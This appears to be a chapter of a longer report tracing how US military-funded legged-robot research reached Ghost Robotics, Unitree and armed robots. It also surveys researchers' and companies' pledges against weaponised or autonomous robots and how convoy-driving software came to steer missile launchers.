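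Kenneally, De and Koditschek (2016) presented Minitaur, a gearless four-legged robot weighing five kilograms, in *Design Principles for a Family of Direct-Drive Legged Robots*. They compared its motor with a conventional one geared at 23 to 1. Minitaur's rotor had about five times the inertia of the conventional motor's rotor, but the inertia felt at the leg was 96 times lower.

But the gearless motor was weaker, sustaining only about two-fifths of the geared motor's torque per kilogram. As a result, motors made up 40% of Minitaur's weight, and heat limited how hard they could push. Minitaur still jumped 48 centimetres. Bigger machines need some gearing, and Kenneally and colleagues calculated that the 33-kilogram MIT Cheetah could not stand indefinitely in every posture without it. MIT compromised with a low gear ratio that multiplied the motors' torque by six and kept most of the sensitivity.

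The Army, through its robotics alliance, and Canada's research council paid for the Penn work. The paper discusses running, jumping and heat, and mentions the military only to acknowledge the grant. ARL was more explicit about LLAMA, its own walking robot from the same alliance. According to Cowan, in *US Army advances robotics development*, ARL said that LLAMA could lighten soldiers' workloads and increase their mobility, protection and lethality.

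### Ghost Robotics

Gavin Kenneally and Avik De had not yet finished their doctorates when they founded Ghost Robotics in 2015 with Jiren Parikh, who became chief executive. Kenneally told Shaw, a writer for Penn's engineering school, that their supervisor, Daniel Koditschek, also advised the company. Penn's robotics centre, the GRASP Lab, lists the firm among its start-ups, and its entry, *Ghost Robotics*, attributes the robots' quick reactions to their gearless design.

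Ghost's first contract came from Naval Special Warfare Command, which oversees the Navy SEALs, so the company had a military customer from the start. The founders took their research with them when they left the university, and that research, rather than the company, moved towards military use.

Most of the robots did not carry weapons. In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2023, Kenneally said that Ghost Robotics' main robot, the Vision 60, guarded the perimeters of eight Air Force bases. It could carry 22 pounds of equipment, and Kenneally suggested that a thermal camera on a border patrol robot could find migrants before they died of heat. Japan's armed forces used Ghost's robots to scout evacuation routes after the 2024 Noto earthquake, according to the company's *Robots in the Real World*.

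Military Times (2022) reported that Ghost presented a robot with a rifle from the company Sword International on its back at the Association of the United States Army's 2021 conference. Parikh defended the partnership. In a remark reprinted in Action Network's *Petition to Shut Down Ghost Robotics*, he said that if government customers needed a weapon on the robot, "we are happy for them to do that".

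According to Poulson's *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding*, the Army's 10th Mountain Division experimented in August 2024 with an M16 rifle on a Vision 60, using a mount from Johns Hopkins APL. The Marines' special operations command evaluated rifle-carrying Vision 60s the same year. The petition also lists Army tests with two other rifles, but the headline of the article it cites for them describes the Army as only considering the idea.

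Ghost itself also advertised the robot as a weapon. Poulson reports that about four months after the company's sale was announced, it published a staged video in which a Vision 60 quickly kills two armed men. The robot had a rifle on a motorised mount, a laser to measure the distance to its targets and an Nvidia computer.

LIG Nex1, a South Korean maker of missiles and torpedoes, agreed in December 2023 to buy 60% of Ghost Robotics for about $240 million and completed the purchase in 2024. Ghost moved out of its offices on a University of Pennsylvania site in January 2025, after long protests.

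All this has produced less of an armed force than the publicity suggests. Roaten's *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV* reports that in December 2025 the American armed forces still had no formal requirement for four-legged robots, the document that normally precedes a large purchase. The new arm was for breaching doors and disposing of bombs. Kenneally told Roaten that the first person into a room suffers most of the casualties, so it was better to "let the robot get shot at". By August 2026 Ghost had shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s, mostly for surveillance and search.

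The reports from Israel are harder to assess. In a 2022 press statement, Ghost Robotics named Israel among the governments that had adopted its robots. According to Poulson, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in early 2024 that the army had bought at least four Vision 60s. 34th Street Magazine, a Penn student publication, reports that the robots carried Israeli Rooster drones in Gaza, and describes a 2023 Israeli television segment in which the robots fire rifles into the distance. But Penn's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025), could not confirm that Israeli forces used Ghost's robots. It noted that the Washington Post had verified the use of robot dogs in Hamas's tunnels but had not named the manufacturer.

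The purchase is therefore fairly well supported, and it is plausible that the robots were used for scouting in Gaza. Armed use there remains an allegation. Poulson's *A Philadelphia company's obscured support for killing Palestinians with autonomous flying bombs* quotes an anonymous activist post claiming that Ghost's robots had carried machine guns against Palestinians, but none of this reporting documents a robot firing at a person.

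### From MIT to Unitree

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, wrote a master's thesis on walking robots at Shanghai University in 2016, the year he started the company. Martina (2026) read the thesis for the Reuters article *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. Wang followed principles consistent with those of MIT's robotics laboratory, called the laboratory's contributions "pioneering" and cited Kenneally's Army-funded paper from Penn. He also listed defence among the possible uses of his work, alongside security, family and education.

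In 2019 MIT presented the Mini Cheetah, a small robot that could do backflips. Ben Katz, who helped develop it, had described its actuators (the units that combine motor and gears) in a master's thesis a few months earlier. Within six months Katz found Chinese companies selling copies on the shopping site AliExpress. He had thought nobody would buy the actuators, so he had not tried to manufacture them.

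Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Joao Ramos, who worked at the same laboratory, said Unitree had copied the robot's shape, structure and design, but credited the company with the engineering that made mass production possible. Kenneally said the Army-funded project had turned into "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale". Jaret Riddick, a former ARL director who oversaw the project, agreed that Unitree had taken over the market it created.

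Unitree says on its website that it "independently developed" its motors, gear reducers, controllers and some of its sensors. The company did not respond to Martina. She reports that it did nothing underhanded, since the researchers had published their results for anyone to use.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wang's thesis shows that Unitree's founder knew the American research, including the paper the Army paid for. The claim that the Go robots copy the Mini Cheetah rests on the word of the people who built the original. Katz and Ramos know the design well, whereas Kenneally competes with Unitree. Unitree could have developed its own motors to fit a body that someone else designed, and Ramos's account allows for that. Wang's thesis also predates the Mini Cheetah by three years, so any copying would have shaped a later product, not the company's beginnings.

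Unitree's main advantage was price. Its Go2, launched in 2023, cost $1,600, while a Vision 60 sells for $165,000 or more. The Vision 60 is larger and made for rain, snow and heat, but a buyer could get about 100 Go2s for the same money. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. According to a government document cited by Kharon, a firm that researches security risks in business, emergency state funding "brought it back to life" when the company nearly collapsed in 2017. Ghost itself bought motors from China until about 2024, when it switched to a South Korean supplier.

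Some of Unitree's American customers were in the military, which had funded the research. The Army earmarked more than $60,000 for four Unitree robots from 2023 onwards, according to The Wire China. In a waiver for one purchase, the Army said that the robot moved differently from others on the market and would suit ARL's research. Martina found an earlier waiver, from September 2023, for two Go2s, which the Army requested because it could not find enough American robots of satisfactory quality. He could not confirm whether that purchase went ahead.

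### Unitree robots with guns

In July 2022 a video appeared of a Unitree robot firing a gun, reportedly the work of a Russian hoverbike maker, Alexander Atamanov. That October Unitree joined several American companies in a public pledge not to arm their robots.

In 2024 a Chinese exercise with Cambodia included Unitree's larger B1 robot alongside armed drones in simulated urban assaults. A Chinese soldier told state television that the robot could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes", according to Kharon. State television also showed a modified B1 firing a mounted assault rifle. *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) reports that in June 2024 American lawmakers wanted military officials to assess the threat.

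Later reports suggest wider use. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, from Shiv Nadar University in India, reports that the Chinese army has introduced modified Go2s in all its major formations on the country's western border since 2024. It also lists a heavier model, the Robot Wolf, which Unitree doesn't make, among the armed robots there. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reported that an armed version of another Unitree robot, the AS2-W, had appeared in military drills a few weeks before the company's announcement. This single trade-press report is weaker evidence than the state television footage.

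Chinese soldiers have trained with armed Unitree robots, but it is less clear who armed them. Unitree says its products are for civilian use, although the Pentagon put the company on a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. 34th Street Magazine writes that Unitree has begun collaborating with the Chinese military to mount rifles on its robots. Martina reports only that state television showed a modified robot with a rifle. An army workshop could have built that robot from a machine on general sale.

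The links between the research and these weapons also differ by model. Katz's comparison concerns the small Go series, but the robot that fired the rifle on Chinese television was a B1. The evidence that American military research contributed to the armed B1 is therefore moderate. The same company made the Go series and the B1, and its founder had studied the research, but nobody has traced the B1's design to it.

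An American test has a closer connection to military-funded research. In September 2023 US Marines attached an anti-armour rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 and fired it remotely. Katz says the Go1's series matches the Mini Cheetah, so the Marines were using a Chinese robot whose design drew on American military money.

### Koditschek's letter

Koditschek's laboratory had contributed to all of this. He had worked on legged robots since the 1980s, and by his own estimate roughly 85% of his research support over his career came from the Pentagon. The National Science Foundation initially paid for all his work after his first faculty appointment in 1983, and he received his first Pentagon grant in 1996. Since 2017, Pentagon grants for his research have totaled just over $10 million, according to 34th Street Magazine.

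For much of that time Koditschek assumed he didn't have to worry about the implications of the research. He told the magazine that he recognised this as a mistake about ten years ago, before Ghost's rifle made news. In May 2021 Penn's robotics centre and a university policy institute held a symposium on autonomous weapons. That November, Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021) published a follow-up plan in *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*. They aimed to get roboticists to adopt positions as a profession, and wanted ethical guidelines for designers and technical advice for governments on questions such as what human control of a weapon requires.

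In November 2021, a month after the conference, Koditschek wrote an open letter to Parikh objecting to Ghost's decision to enter an "active partnership toward the creation of an armed quadruped". He said that this "corrupts the very aims and nature of robotics research" and demanded that the company remove his laboratory's name from its website and publicity. He was certain that putting guns on small, agile machines that might soon be everywhere "transgresses a crucial ethical barrier".

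In the passage of the letter that Action Network reprints, Koditschek wrote that there were persuasive arguments for using the term "weapons of mass destruction" if hundreds of armed robots operated as an autonomously coordinated swarm. The objection to arming even one robot was separate. 34th Street Magazine reports more broadly that the letter called Ghost's robots "weapons of mass destruction".

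The letter had little effect on the company. About a year later, in its statement on a lawsuit by Boston Dynamics, Ghost Robotics still described itself as born from research "under the tutelage of the esteemed Prof. Dan Koditschek". The professional initiative gained less support than Koditschek had hoped. He says this was partly because "huge flows of money" discourage researchers from examining what their machines can and can't do. One of his co-organisers, Michael Horowitz, joined the Pentagon in 2023 and worked on speeding up AI adoption and on rules for the responsible use of AI.

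By 2026 Koditschek had changed his mind about Ghost. "I'm quite comfortable with the Ghost Robotics position", he told 34th Street Magazine, comparing the firm to a carmaker that can't control what military laboratories do with its vehicles. He said he would not judge arms manufacturers any more than people fighting for their liberty in Ukraine. He was still horrified by the use of robots in war, he said, and wanted democratic politics to set the limits.

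Dependence on Pentagon money does not explain the change, because he was just as dependent when he wrote the letter. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began three months later, and his mention of Ukraine suggests that the war influenced him. But the comparison with carmakers does not answer his 2021 objection, which was that Ghost itself chose to help create an armed robot, not that it failed to control its customers. A carmaker that exhibited a truck with a machine gun, and later released a film of the truck killing people, would be in a different position from one that only sold trucks.

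### Ghost's case for leaving it to governments

Ghost Robotics gives a more general answer in *Robots in the Real World*, arguing that in a democracy policy "should be determined by the elected government and not by individual companies". It points to a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons and to the State Department's control over which countries can buy advanced American technology. Kenneally adds that weapons on robots may keep soldiers out of danger, and that a robot's "chain of command starts—and ends—with people".

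Ghost also criticises the companies' pledge for covering "general purpose" robots without defining them. It cites the armed Unitree robots as proof that signing made little difference, which is a strong point. One manufacturer's refusal doesn't bind any other, and voters can't remove a company's directors as they can a government.

Even so, the argument doesn't fully support Ghost's position. An elected government decides which weapons an army may buy and use, but it doesn't oblige any particular company to help make them. Boston Dynamics operates under the same American laws and chose not to arm its robots. Companies also influence policy, for example by showing generals an armed robot that nobody had formally requested. The argument also depends on governments keeping their safeguards, but 34th Street Magazine reports that the Pentagon has cut the staff of its programme for reducing civilian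 harm by almost 90%.

### Humanoids for the infantry

The Army is now looking at two-legged robots. Its xTechHumanoid competition drew 103 proposals, from which officials chose ten finalists and gave each $25,000. Five winners emerged from a live event at Quantico, Virginia, in September 2026, according to *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026). One was IHMC Robotics, from the Florida institute that came second in DARPA's 2015 disaster-response contest.

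Some of the work, such as clearing obstacles, would be familiar to a team from that contest. Firefighting was also on the Army's list, but so was checkpoint security, and the 2025 announcement placed the tasks within a small unit's combat mission. None of these tasks requires a weapon, although checkpoint guards are usually armed.

The robots are far from meeting the Army's specifications. Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, told Terrill that each requirement on its own exceeded what current technology could do. For example, he said no robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and keep working for 24 hours.

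## Pledges not to arm robots, 2014–2026

Ghost Robotics wants elected governments to decide whether robots carry weapons, but other companies and thousands of researchers have set their own limits. A Canadian robot maker promised in 2014 not to build machines that kill without a human decision, AI researchers made similar statements in 2015 and 2018, and six companies pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots. These promises cover different weapons, and nearly all of them allow robots that scout for an army or guard its bases.

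### A professor who refused the money

The strictest promise predates these pledges and covers only one person, Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist and pacifist. He finished his doctorate at MIT in 1977 and did his early research on cognitive maps, the mental knowledge people use to find their way. During a postdoctoral year on a DARPA grant, he found that the only agency interested in this work wanted it for smart cruise missiles. He switched to AI in medicine and has refused military money ever since.

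Kuipers acknowledges that armed forces pay for some "virtuous" research, but he turns down military grants even for harmless work. He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that his refusal is a testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful". If he took military money for some projects, people would have to study his grants to learn what he stood for.

Kuipers's other reason is what he had seen happen to colleagues, which he described in the 2003 Village Voice article *Make Robots Not War*. A researcher starts with a grant for work that is "completely fine". At the first renewal, the programme officer asks for the same research with a military example in the proposal. At the next, money for pure research is short, but there is money for an application the armed forces need. Later the researcher has to visit commanders and persuade them that the work will help in the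 field. Each step is small, and by then students depend on the grant. Kuipers said that after a decade or two "you have become a different person".

This account describes drift in the researcher, whereas most cases of capability drift concern a machine. It is plausible, but it relies on one man's memory of unnamed colleagues and omits researchers who took military funding without changing their research. Not everyone can refuse that funding as Kuipers did. Steven Aftergood, a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Village Voice that in many fields the Pentagon was the only available funder.

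Refusing military money does not keep research out of weapons either. Kuipers later returned to maps, and in 1991 he published a method for robots to explore and map unfamiliar places. Any army could read it. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who also refused military grants, accepted that the Pentagon might use his published results, but he wanted to avoid responsibility for helping it.

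### Clearpath and the statements on autonomous weapons

Clearpath Robotics, founded by graduates of the University of Waterloo in Canada, took a narrower position in August 2014, when it published an open letter supporting a ban on "killer robots". Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) described it as probably the first company to do so. Clearpath had 56 employees, and its customers included the Canadian defence department and the Pentagon. In Robohub's *Clearpath's public stance on killer robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility*, co-founder Ryan Gariepy acknowledged a risk to the business but thought the decision was right.

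Clearpath defined a "killer robot" as a system that can take potentially lethal action without a person making the final decision. This definition excludes SWORDS, the machine-gun robot that the Army sent to Iraq, because a soldier fired its gun by remote control. Clearpath also said it would keep supplying armed forces, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue, although reconnaissance can itself serve lethal purposes.

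A year later the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines went further and rejected all development of robots for military operations. Robohub called it the first research centre in the world with such a policy, but German universities had been adopting civil clauses since 1986.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised the two largest statements. Its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The proposed ban explicitly excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots choose every target. The letter did not commit signers to anything about their own work. An early count by the institute gave 20,171 signatures, only 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

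The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) committed its signers to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. More than 160 organisations, including Google DeepMind and Clearpath, and 2,400 people had signed by the launch, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). The signers described the pledge as a standard for themselves while laws were lacking. It has no procedure for investigating or removing signers.

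### The boycott of KAIST

In 2018, researchers tried a stronger method against KAIST, the South Korean university that had won DARPA's disaster-response contest in 2015. On 20 February, KAIST opened a research centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times (2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that the centre's four priorities included an AI command system and navigation software for uncrewed submarines. According to the same article, AI weapons would find and destroy targets without human control.

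Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised a response from researchers in 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Kuipers. In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects. They would lift the boycott once Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

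Shin gave that assurance almost immediately. He said the centre would work on logistics, uncrewed navigation and aviation training, and he repeated the researchers' phrase about human control (Times Higher Education, *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*). All 56 signers called off the boycott within days of the letter's planned release on 4 April (Times Higher Education, *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018).

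The researchers got the promise they asked for, but it was narrow. Nobody had defined "meaningful human control", and a submarine that steers itself while a person decides when to fire would probably meet that standard. Walsh said that Shin's reply had left some questions unanswered. The Korea Times noted that the submarine software that worried Walsh was one of the centre's four tasks.

KAIST's defence work has since grown. In 2023 Hanwha Aerospace opened a centre there to develop self-driving military vehicles that can cross rough ground without a map and withstand radio jamming, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. KAIST also runs a centre for defence swarms, where LIG Nex1, the majority owner of Ghost Robotics, works on combat by mixed teams of people and machines. In 2025 KAIST agreed to set up another centre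 for autonomous defence systems, The Asia Business Daily reported. This work does not necessarily break Shin's promise, because the boycotters had not asked KAIST to give up military research, and Walsh had recommended robots for clearing minefields.

### The 2022 letter

By 2022 the immediate worry was cheaper, cruder armed robots. Hobbyists and small firms were filming walking robots with guns on their backs, and the makers of such robots feared for the industry's reputation. In October Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and Unitree signed a letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". Open Robotics, which develops the ROS toolkit, wrote in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) that it had discussed the problem with the others over the previous year.

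Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* printed the text in full. The companies firmly promise only that they "will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and will not support others in doing so. They make weaker commitments to review customers' plans "when possible" and to "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk.

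The table compares this letter with the earlier promises.

| Promise | Who is bound | What they refuse | What remains open | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuipers, late 1970s onwards | One professor | All military research money | Other people's use of his published work | His own conscience |
| Clearpath, 2014 | One company | Weapons that can kill without a final human decision | Weapons a person fires; military logistics and reconnaissance | None |
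| Open letter, 2015 | Nobody; it asks for a ban | Offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Cruise missiles, remotely piloted drones | None |
| Pledge, 2018 | People and organisations that sign | Any part in weapons that select and attack targets by themselves | Weapons a person fires | None |
| KAIST, 2018 | One university | Autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Other defence research | Threat of a new boycott |
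| Six companies, 2022 | The companies that sign | Weapons on their general-purpose robots, and help for others who add them | Scouting, guarding, sales to armed forces, other kinds of robot | Review of customers "when possible" |

The 2018 pledge concerns who decides to fire, and the 2022 letter concerns what the robot carries. A soldier who fires a rifle from a walking robot by remote control does not violate the 2018 pledge, but a company that sold the robot for that purpose would break the 2022 letter. Building a weapon drone that picks its own targets would violate the 2018 pledge but not the 2022 letter, which covers only general-purpose robots. Clearpath signed both, so these two documents restrict it more than they restrict the other five signatories of the letter.

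Even together, the pledges would permit a robot that finds targets for artillery. The 2022 signers wrote of "adding weapons" and the "attachment of weaponry", which would not cover a camera. In Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand*, Catherine Connolly welcomed the letter but noted that it didn't rule out work with armies or police on other kinds of robot, and quoted a journalist who observed that it left surveillance and reconnaissance open.

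The letter is also ambiguous about whether signers may arm robots for governments. The companies added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use for defence and law enforcement. Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, took this to mean that the firms objected only to weapons in private hands. But the main promise has no exception for armies, and "existing technologies" could just as well mean the armed drones and bomb-disposal robots that states already had in 2022. Under Ventresca's reading, a signer could arm its robots for a defence ministry, but under the other it could sell the ministry only unarmed ones.

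### What the signers did next

Boston Dynamics has worked with militaries in ways the letter allowed. In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026), the company's chief legal officer told a House subcommittee on 30 June that American and allied military agencies used the company's robots to deal with improvised bombs, guard the perimeters of valuable sites and enter dangerous spaces. He cited a contract with the Dutch defence ministry. He also called advanced mobile robots "dual-use" and said that a robot able to navigate complex environments "will eventually be useful in the battlefield".

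The robots Fiorillo described carry no weapons, so they do not break the 2022 promise. But the emphasis has changed since the letter, which presented such robots as co-workers in industry and companions at home. When the letter appeared, Ventresca reported that Boston Dynamics said its technology was not designed for surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with patrolling a perimeter. Fiorillo was asking Congress for a national robotics strategy and for agencies to buy more robots, so he had reason to stress their military value. He also asked for clear prohibitions on misuse.

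The letter does not bind Boston Dynamics' parent or sister companies. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and also controls Hyundai Rotem, South Korea's only tank manufacturer. Connolly reported that Rotem was developing an armed walking robot for counter-terrorism and had described another of its military robots, with legs and wheels, as "based on" Boston Dynamics' Spot. That description suggests that Spot's design had already reached Rotem, but it doesn't establish that Boston Dynamics helped or that the second robot was armed. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Rotem agreed in October 2025 to develop military drone technology with Shield AI, an American company whose software flies combat aircraft and drones.

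Unitree's case is worse. Chinese and American troops have both mounted weapons on its robots. No public document shows that the company fitted the weapons or knew of the plans, so it has not clearly broken its promise not to weaponize its robots. Its pledge to review customers seems less meaningful, since a company that sells thousands of cheap robots can hardly question every buyer.

Fiorillo also cited a four-legged robot, armed with a flamethrower, that the American company Throwflame sells openly. He called it "obviously" a Unitree machine under another name. Fiorillo speaks for a competitor, so his word alone is weak evidence. If he is right, Unitree could easily find out what this customer does with its robots.

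34th Street Magazine judged in April 2026 that Unitree's pledge "may soon be broken" and that the other five firms had kept theirs. It gave no company-by-company evidence, and the pledge's wording makes some breaches hard to define. Open Robotics, for example, promised not to support the weaponization of its software, but its Robot Operating System (ROS) is open source, so the company cannot control whether somebody runs it on an armed robot.

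### Exyn and Range

Exyn Technologies, a University of Pennsylvania spin-off that makes self-flying mapping drones, did not sign the 2022 letter but had a similar policy. The company wrote on its website, "We do not support the weaponization of our autonomous systems", and said it opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons. 34th Street Magazine found that the page had disappeared by 29 March 2026.

Exyn began exploring defence work in 2025 and set up a wholly owned subsidiary called Range. Exyn's chief operating officer, Ben Williams, told the magazine Range was for government customers and "not defense specifically". On its website, Range described itself as "focused exclusively on defense" and wrote of advancing "the future of robotic warfare". Williams said the policy on weapons was functionally unchanged and weaponization was "not something that we're pursuing".

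He may be right, since a mapping drone can do plenty of unarmed work in an army. Exyn has a new customer, which is one of the transfer routes described earlier, and there is no evidence yet of a new payload. But the old policy also promised technology that "does not put lives at risk", which fits poorly with a robotic warfare business. Exyn had made the promise alone and could withdraw it by deleting a page. The University of Pennsylvania and Vijay Kumar, the engineering dean whose research Exyn drew on, both owned shares in the company, though Kumar had no part in its decisions.

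### What AI professionals think of Pentagon work

Pledges attract people with strong views, so they are a poor guide to what the rest of the profession thinks. A 2020 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is a better guide. Most of the American AI professionals it surveyed were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and they were more willing when a project had humanitarian uses.

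The second result suggests that DARPA's Gill Pratt was right to think disaster relief would attract talented people, which was part of his reason for choosing it. It also means that a humanitarian purpose can bring in people who would have refused a weapons project, and who may object if the purpose changes.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the wave of defence start-ups that followed. It also covered AI professionals in general, many of whom have never built a robot. The recent evidence about roboticists is anecdotal. Koditschek told 34th Street Magazine that "very few robotics faculty" lack a close association with the Pentagon, but that describes their funding, and people can accept a grant despite misgivings.

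Students may be more divided, though the two sources for this did not measure student opinion. *A Critical Discussion of Student Ethical Responsibility and University Militarism* (2026), a theoretical paper from the American Society for Engineering Education's proceedings, notes conflicted views of military work among engineering students. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official at Penn, guessed that for every student who objects to the university's defence ties, another is earning summer money from them.

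### Norms and lost sales

Supporters of pledges expect them to change what the profession considers acceptable. In *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think*, Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019) argue that roboticists should care who pays them, because a grant lends the researcher's good name to the funder and because senior scientists have a particular duty to show younger ones that it is possible to work by their principles. They also think that funders' priorities change what researchers do, and give the example of the National Science Foundation's civilian robotics programme, in which 22% of the funded pairs of co-authors had not worked together before.

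The sequence of promises gives this view some support. Clearpath acted alone in 2014, but by 2018 more than 160 organisations had joined a similar pledge, and even Exyn, a small drone company, published a policy. The signers of the 2015 letter compared themselves to the chemists and physicists who had backed bans on chemical and blinding laser weapons. Those bans became treaties, but a UN conference in 2021 failed to agree on a ban on autonomous weapons after countries including the United States, Britain and Russia objected, according to Ventresca. No law required Exyn to keep to the norm, and it did so only until it wanted defence customers.

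Critics expect that if one company refuses to sell armed robots, the buyer will go to another. Suppose an army wants 100 armed walking robots and five companies could supply them. If one refuses, the army buys all 100 from the other four. If all five refuse, it can buy unarmed robots and mount the guns itself, much as US Marines did with a Unitree robot. The refusals may raise the price and cause delay, but they reduce the number of armed robots only if the army gives up.

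The evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes this. Fiorillo testified that Boston Dynamics dominated the market for research robots from 2020 to 2022, then lost market share to cheaper Chinese models. Lower prices explain that shift better than the pledge does, especially as Unitree had signed the same letter. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, had shown an armed robot before the letter appeared. Because there was no formal American requirement for four-legged robots, signers had few large orders to lose.

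A refusal has more force when the other side can't easily replace what it loses. The KAIST boycott worked quickly because a university that wants international standing needs foreign colleagues, and 56 prominent ones threatened to stop working with it. But an army that wants a robot to carry a rifle has had more alternatives.

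## Supply and evacuation robots that came to carry weapons, 2004–2026

Often the simplest alternative is a robot that the army already bought to carry supplies or wounded soldiers. American agencies have paid for load-carrying robots since the early 2000s. One project's walking cargo robot ended up in storage, and another project produced software that now drives missile launchers. In Ukraine, ground robots made more than 25,000 supply and evacuation trips in August 2026, and some units have put machine guns on theirs.

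### BigDog, LS3 and the squad's equipment

BigDog, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, began in 2002 under a DARPA programme on machines that imitate animals, according to Scientific American's *Leggy "BigDog" Robot Set to Step Up for the Military*. In January 2004 the Army's vehicle command gave two companies $2.25 million to prototype a mechanical dog that could carry ammunition, food and supplies. Soldiers were carrying as much as 100 pounds, and the Army hoped a robot could take up to half of that. *Drone Doggie Built for War* reports that Army scientists doubted whether wheeled vehicles could follow troops up stairs and over mountain passes.

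According to DARPA, BigDog ran at 10 kilometres an hour, climbed 35-degree slopes and carried up to 150 kilograms. Its makers also hoped the technology would lead to robots that did chores and provided care in people's homes, as Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues wrote in *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*.

In 2009 DARPA started a five-year, $54 million project for a larger successor, the Legged Squad Support System (LS3). According to Cronk's *Robot to Serve as Future Military's 'Pack Mule'* (2012), the robot was meant to carry 400 pounds, walk 20 miles at a time, recharge the squad's radios and obey about ten basic commands, as a trained animal obeys its handler. Boston Dynamics' contract was worth $32 million at first. DARPA added $10 million in 2013, partly for a quieter power supply and better protection against small-arms fire, according to Washington Technology's *Boston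 Dynamics wins $10M contract to develop new walking robot* (2013).

The Marines put LS3 into storage, mainly because it was too noisy. Fortune (2015) quoted a spokesman for the Marines' Warfighting Lab, who said that troops saw "a loud robot that’s going to give away their position". The Marines also struggled to repair LS3 in the field and to fit it into ordinary patrols. DARPA's published aims did not include a weapon, and a carrier that troops won't take on patrol would also make a poor gun platform.

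The Army got a usable carrier by switching from legs to wheels. In 2019 it chose General Dynamics to build the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET), an eight-wheeled vehicle that carries a squad's equipment. American troops had tested the design with a heavy machine gun in field experiments before the large order for an unarmed version. Hodge Seck (2026) reports in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* that S-MET can now also run driving software from Overland AI, a University of Washington spin-off whose software has driven a Marine missile launcher. An armed, self-driving S-MET could therefore combine a vehicle, software and a gun from three different companies.

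### From desert races to missile launchers

Driverless trucks have a longer documented path to weapons. On 13 March 2004 DARPA held its first Grand Challenge, a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered 7.5 miles. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the next year, and six of eleven finished a 2007 race through staged city traffic.

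DARPA (2014) describes the Grand Challenge's long-term aim as replacing people in dangerous military operations "such as supply convoys". The article *DARPA Grand Challenge* instead gives the aim as meeting a military mandate to make a third of American ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The purpose therefore included fighting vehicles from the start, whatever the individual teams intended.

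One of the 2004 entrants was TerraMax, from the military vehicle maker Oshkosh. According to Army Technology, Oshkosh later developed TerraMax for the Marine Corps and offered it for convoys and for clearing bombs from roads. Meanwhile the Army, which had worked on driverless vehicles since 1999, concentrated on leader-follower, a method in which a soldier drives the first truck and the trucks behind it follow without drivers.

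Slides from 2017 by the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office describe the equipment as two kits. The "by-wire" kit physically controls a particular vehicle, for example by turning its wheels. The autonomy kit plans the driving and fits any vehicle whose by-wire kit follows the same standard. In 2018 the Army awarded Robotic Research, a Maryland company, $49.7 million for convoy autonomy kits, while Oshkosh supplied the by-wire kit. *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* (Tadjdeh, 2022) reports that one transport company had 60 of the trucks by early 2022.

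Because the autonomy kit was portable, it could also drive a weapon. Aliotta (2021), in *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires*, reports that the Marine Corps took a version of the Army's convoy software for ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed missile launcher that Oshkosh builds on a light military truck. According to Oshkosh Defense (2021), one of these launchers hit a target at sea with an anti-ship missile in August 2021. Jim Frelk, a senior vice-president at Robotic Research, told Tadjdeh that the kit tested on convoys was going onto "weaponized systems". He described adapting it from roads to open country as "a tweaking of the system, not a whole new system".

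The launcher is also a documented case of a weapon using software built on the Robot Operating System, the open toolkit for civilian robots. Tadjdeh reports that the launcher used a version of the Army's library of driving software, which builds on the toolkit's military version, ROS-M. The library steers the launcher but does not aim the missile.

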